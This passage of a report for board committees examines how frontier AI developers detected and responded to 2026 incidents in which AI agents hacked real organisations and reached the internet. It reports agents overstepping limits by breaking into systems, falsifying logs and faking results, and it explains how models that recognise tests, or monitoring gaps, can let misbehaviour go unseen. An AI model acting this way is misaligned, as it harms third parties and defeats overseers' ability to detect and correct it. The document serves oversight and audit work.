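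OpenAI took longer to learn of another incident. On 18 June, its agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of this in August, more than six weeks later.

### Anthropic's search of old records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in all. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic could reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection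 open.

Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look. US Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. This criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

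Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the runs, it would have had only a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). Checking 10% would have raised the chance to 47%, and checking half to 98%. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise the problem. A committee that hears "we review a sample" should ask how large the sample is and whether it includes all the riskiest runs.

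Anthropic also had trouble with triage. Its automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic's monitoring of chats also had a gap. The company uses classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden, to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not cover chats with contractors. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Testing the classifiers on customers' chats, however often, would not have revealed it.

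The table compares the incidents for which the companies have described both the discovery and their response:

| Event | Discovery | Discoverer | Detection lag | Monitoring changes announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents start a message board on 12 May and reach the internet by 26 May | Late May | An internal team | About two weeks, but leaders of the July response were still unaware on 5 July | Rules on what staff must escalate and who can stop a run |
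| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days for OpenAI | Chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools; alerts to staff day and night |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | 23–24 July | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | A classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen; monitoring rules for outside testers |

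OpenAI also plans to add automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, which would amount to frequent seeded tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause a run unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The 20 September incident suggests that detection has improved more than response. Monitoring flagged the agent within minutes. But if OpenAI classed the alert as severe, its new 30-minute target for pausing the run applied, and staff missed it by about two hours. OpenAI is working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

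### Proposals for internal audit

Schuett (2024) was among the first to argue that AI developers need internal auditors, because tests of a model don't show whether its developer manages risk well. He also noted that audits could delay releases, that few auditors have the technical knowledge, and that it is hard for them to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Pay may make independence harder still. An auditor who owns a lot of the company's shares loses money if a finding delays a product, so the board could pay its auditors in cash.

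*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* builds on this work and divides audits into three levels. The last column applies them to OpenAI's incident:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | What an audit before July might have found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether tests measure dangerous abilities correctly and safeguards block harmful answers | Fastest | Agents with impossible tasks tried to cheat |
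| System | Whether logging, monitoring, access controls and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the hacking tests |
| Governance | Who can stop a run or a release, and which problems reach the board | Slowest | Staff lacked clear rules for escalating what they saw in May |

Model audits cost the most and interfere most with releases. System audits can use many of the skills that ordinary technology auditors already have. Because the incidents of 2026 mostly involved gaps in coverage, triage and escalation, a board with money for only one audit should probably start with a system audit.

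Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model could be three releases out of date by the next audit. The paper recommends auditing different subjects at different frequencies. A reasonable schedule would be to audit governance every year, monitoring every quarter, and each important new model before staff use it widely inside the company.

The company also has to decide what auditors can see. The paper distinguishes four kinds of information:

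- structural, such as policies and organisation charts;
- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
- technical, such as logs, code and test results.

An auditor without technical access could have confirmed that OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, but probably not that they were off during the hacking tests. Technical access allows much better checks but makes leaks more likely. The company can limit this risk by giving each auditor only the material they need, for a limited time and in a secure room, and by reserving the most sensitive material for auditors it employs.

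### An audit of agent logs

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to log every action by its agents and to have a monitor check the logs within five minutes. Internal auditors examine how well this worked in September. Their audit covers every run in which an agent could use tools, including tests at outside firms.

Every run uses computing power, so the auditors first count the runs from the billing records. Counting logs would leave out any run that nobody logged. The auditors find 52,000 runs, of which 49,400 (95%) have logs. The other 2,600 are all hacking tests at an outside firm. The developer ran only 4,000 hacking tests that month, so it has no logs for 65% of its riskiest runs.

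The auditors then choose 60 logged runs at random and compare each log with network records that another team keeps on separate systems. The comparison matters because METR found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect its monitors' logs. At this developer, 59 logs match. The other stops after 20 hours because the file reached its maximum size, but the agent worked for 31 hours. The auditors look up every run longer than 20 hours and find 310, all with incomplete logs.

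To test the monitor, the auditors need an agent that breaks a rule, but asking a real agent to do so could be dangerous, so they write a simple program that imitates an agent opening a forbidden but harmless internal page. They use it 30 times, by day and by night, in different kinds of agent run. The monitor flags 27 of the 30 attempts within five minutes, so its observed miss rate is 10%, with a 95% upper bound of about 24%. All three misses occur in runs where several agents work together.

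Responders decided on 19 of the 27 alerts within the required 30 minutes. The other eight went only to the researcher in charge of the run, who let it continue each time.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No logs from the outside testing firm | Head of model testing | Before the next hacking test | Auditors match a week of the firm's runs to the billing records |
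| Logs stop after 20 hours | Head of infrastructure | 14 days | A harmless program runs for 40 hours and breaks a rule in the last one |
| The monitor misses events when agents work together | Head of agent monitoring | 45 days | Auditors repeat all 30 planted events |
| Some alerts go only to the researcher in charge | CISO | 7 days | Auditors plant an event at night and time the response of the security team |

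By the retest in November, the developer has introduced a new model whose agents work in much larger groups. The engineers have fixed the cause of the three misses, but the monitor now misses five of the 30 planted events, all in groups of more than 50 agents. The finding therefore stays open, and the committee has to decide whether to limit group size until the monitor improves.

### External auditors and embedded evaluators

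An outside auditor can check the same things with more independence if the company lets it see enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how much trust an audit deserves. At level 1, the best practice in January 2026, auditors mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they examine risks across the whole company, see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

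Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Until then, a board that receives a favourable audit has to remember that the auditors may have relied on managers' honesty.

METR's investigation at OpenAI had features of level 2 because OpenAI gave the researchers over a thousand unredacted records of agents' reasoning and actions. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data, although it provided a more complete set after METR pointed out gaps. A board can ask any external auditor who chose the data and what the auditor asked for but didn't get.

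Brundage and his co-authors have some interest in this market. His organisation, AVERI, promotes AI auditing, and other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. The paper does propose strict rules for auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and their auditors, and a public-interest body to audit the auditors.

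In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. By December, both had appointed some:

| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and tools like those of its own risk staff | Anthropic can't block reports but can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information |
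| Anthropic | Accenture, led by its AI business Faculty | Planned access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic said in October that standards for reporting were not settled |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
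| OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Depends on what each assessment needs | Terms may differ from Apollo's |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of Anthropic's three evaluator tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. When an evaluation is described as independent, directors should therefore ask which tier the evaluator was in.

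In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but points out that the arrangement is more limited than its chief executive's pledge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's safety committee could ask Apollo to brief it in private on what employees said, so that these limits restrict only what the public learns.

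Evaluators' independence also varies. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An audit committee would normally reject a financial auditor with such business ties. METR took no payment for its OpenAI investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it made some editing decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

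Evaluators are scarce as well. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. METR now works inside both companies, so a weakness in its methods could leave the same gap at each. A board could reduce this risk by having a second evaluator repeat a few of the most important tests with its own methods.

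### How AI differs from ordinary cybersecurity

AI models change within months, whereas a company's payment system usually changes gradually enough that last year's audit is still useful. OpenAI began training the model behind most of the July attack in May or June, so an audit in April couldn't have tested it. A check just before release would also have missed it, because the company never intended to release that model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new model or a new tool for agents would be an obvious reason to test again.

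Nobody has the data to estimate how often AI catastrophes will happen, whereas banks can estimate how often fraud happens because they see it every day. If five developers had each operated for three years without a catastrophe, that record would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 18% per company per year, by the rule for tests without a miss. That figure assumes that new models are no more dangerous than old ones. Directors can learn more from smaller incidents, although any count of them depends on how hard companies look. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, got out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

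Auditors of frontier models also need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, including unreleased models, training data and records of the models' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 word-for-word excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive full reports even when the company publishes only a summary.

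The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test breaks the assumption that tests resemble real events. Anthropic's incidents show how much a model's view of its setting can matter, although in these cases the models often mistook reality for a test:

- Mythos 5 identified early on that its action would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation and continued.
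- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Three incidents with different tasks can't show which model is safest. But the last one shows that a model's behaviour can change when it classifies a situation as real. The opposite change would be dangerous, because the model would pass its tests and misbehave in use.

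Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. If testers run 300 tests, only the 60 it doesn't recognise can reveal the problem. The model has about a 30% chance of passing all 300 (0.98⁶⁰). A tester who counted every test would then conclude that it breaks the rule less than 1% of the time, but those 60 tests support a bound of only about 5%. If the model recognised every test, running more of them wouldn't help.

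The program that imitated an agent in the logging audit partly avoids this problem, because it tests the monitor rather than the model. But some monitors are AI models themselves, so they could also respond differently to an artificial event. Records of ordinary work are often better evidence of the model's own behaviour than tests are. Developers can also rerun a test with small changes that make it look more or less real, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic is doing this with the models from its incidents.

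More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can cause real damage. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Sealed tests are safer, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about how models behave in other settings (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what it later found. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

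### What a committee could ask for now

A board committee can ask for evidence on each of these problems without waiting for new laws or common standards:

| Request | Evidence that would answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Show that monitoring covers every agent that can use tools | A list of runs from billing records, including those at outside testers and contractors, matched to the logs |
| Show that the monitors can detect rule-breaking by the newest agents | Planted events chosen by someone outside the monitoring team, with the model version, number of misses and upper bound |
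| Show what happens after a severe alert | The time until someone decided and the time until the run stopped, plus every case in which staff let a run continue |
| Search old records with the newest monitor | The number of runs searched, the incidents that earlier monitors missed and the detection lag for each |
| Show whether test results apply to ordinary work | An estimate of how often models recognise tests, and the rate of rule-breaking in tests and in everyday internal use |
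| Provide the external evaluators' full findings | The unredacted report, what was out of scope, the evaluators' financial ties and the changes that would make the findings out of date |

A committee meeting for the first time in January 2027 could have some of this evidence within weeks. Developers should already have billing records and alert histories, and Anthropic's review shows that a search of old records can find serious incidents in two days. Estimating how often models recognise tests will take longer and may not produce a reliable number. Until the committee has one, it should give more weight to what agents have done in everyday use than to a perfect test score.
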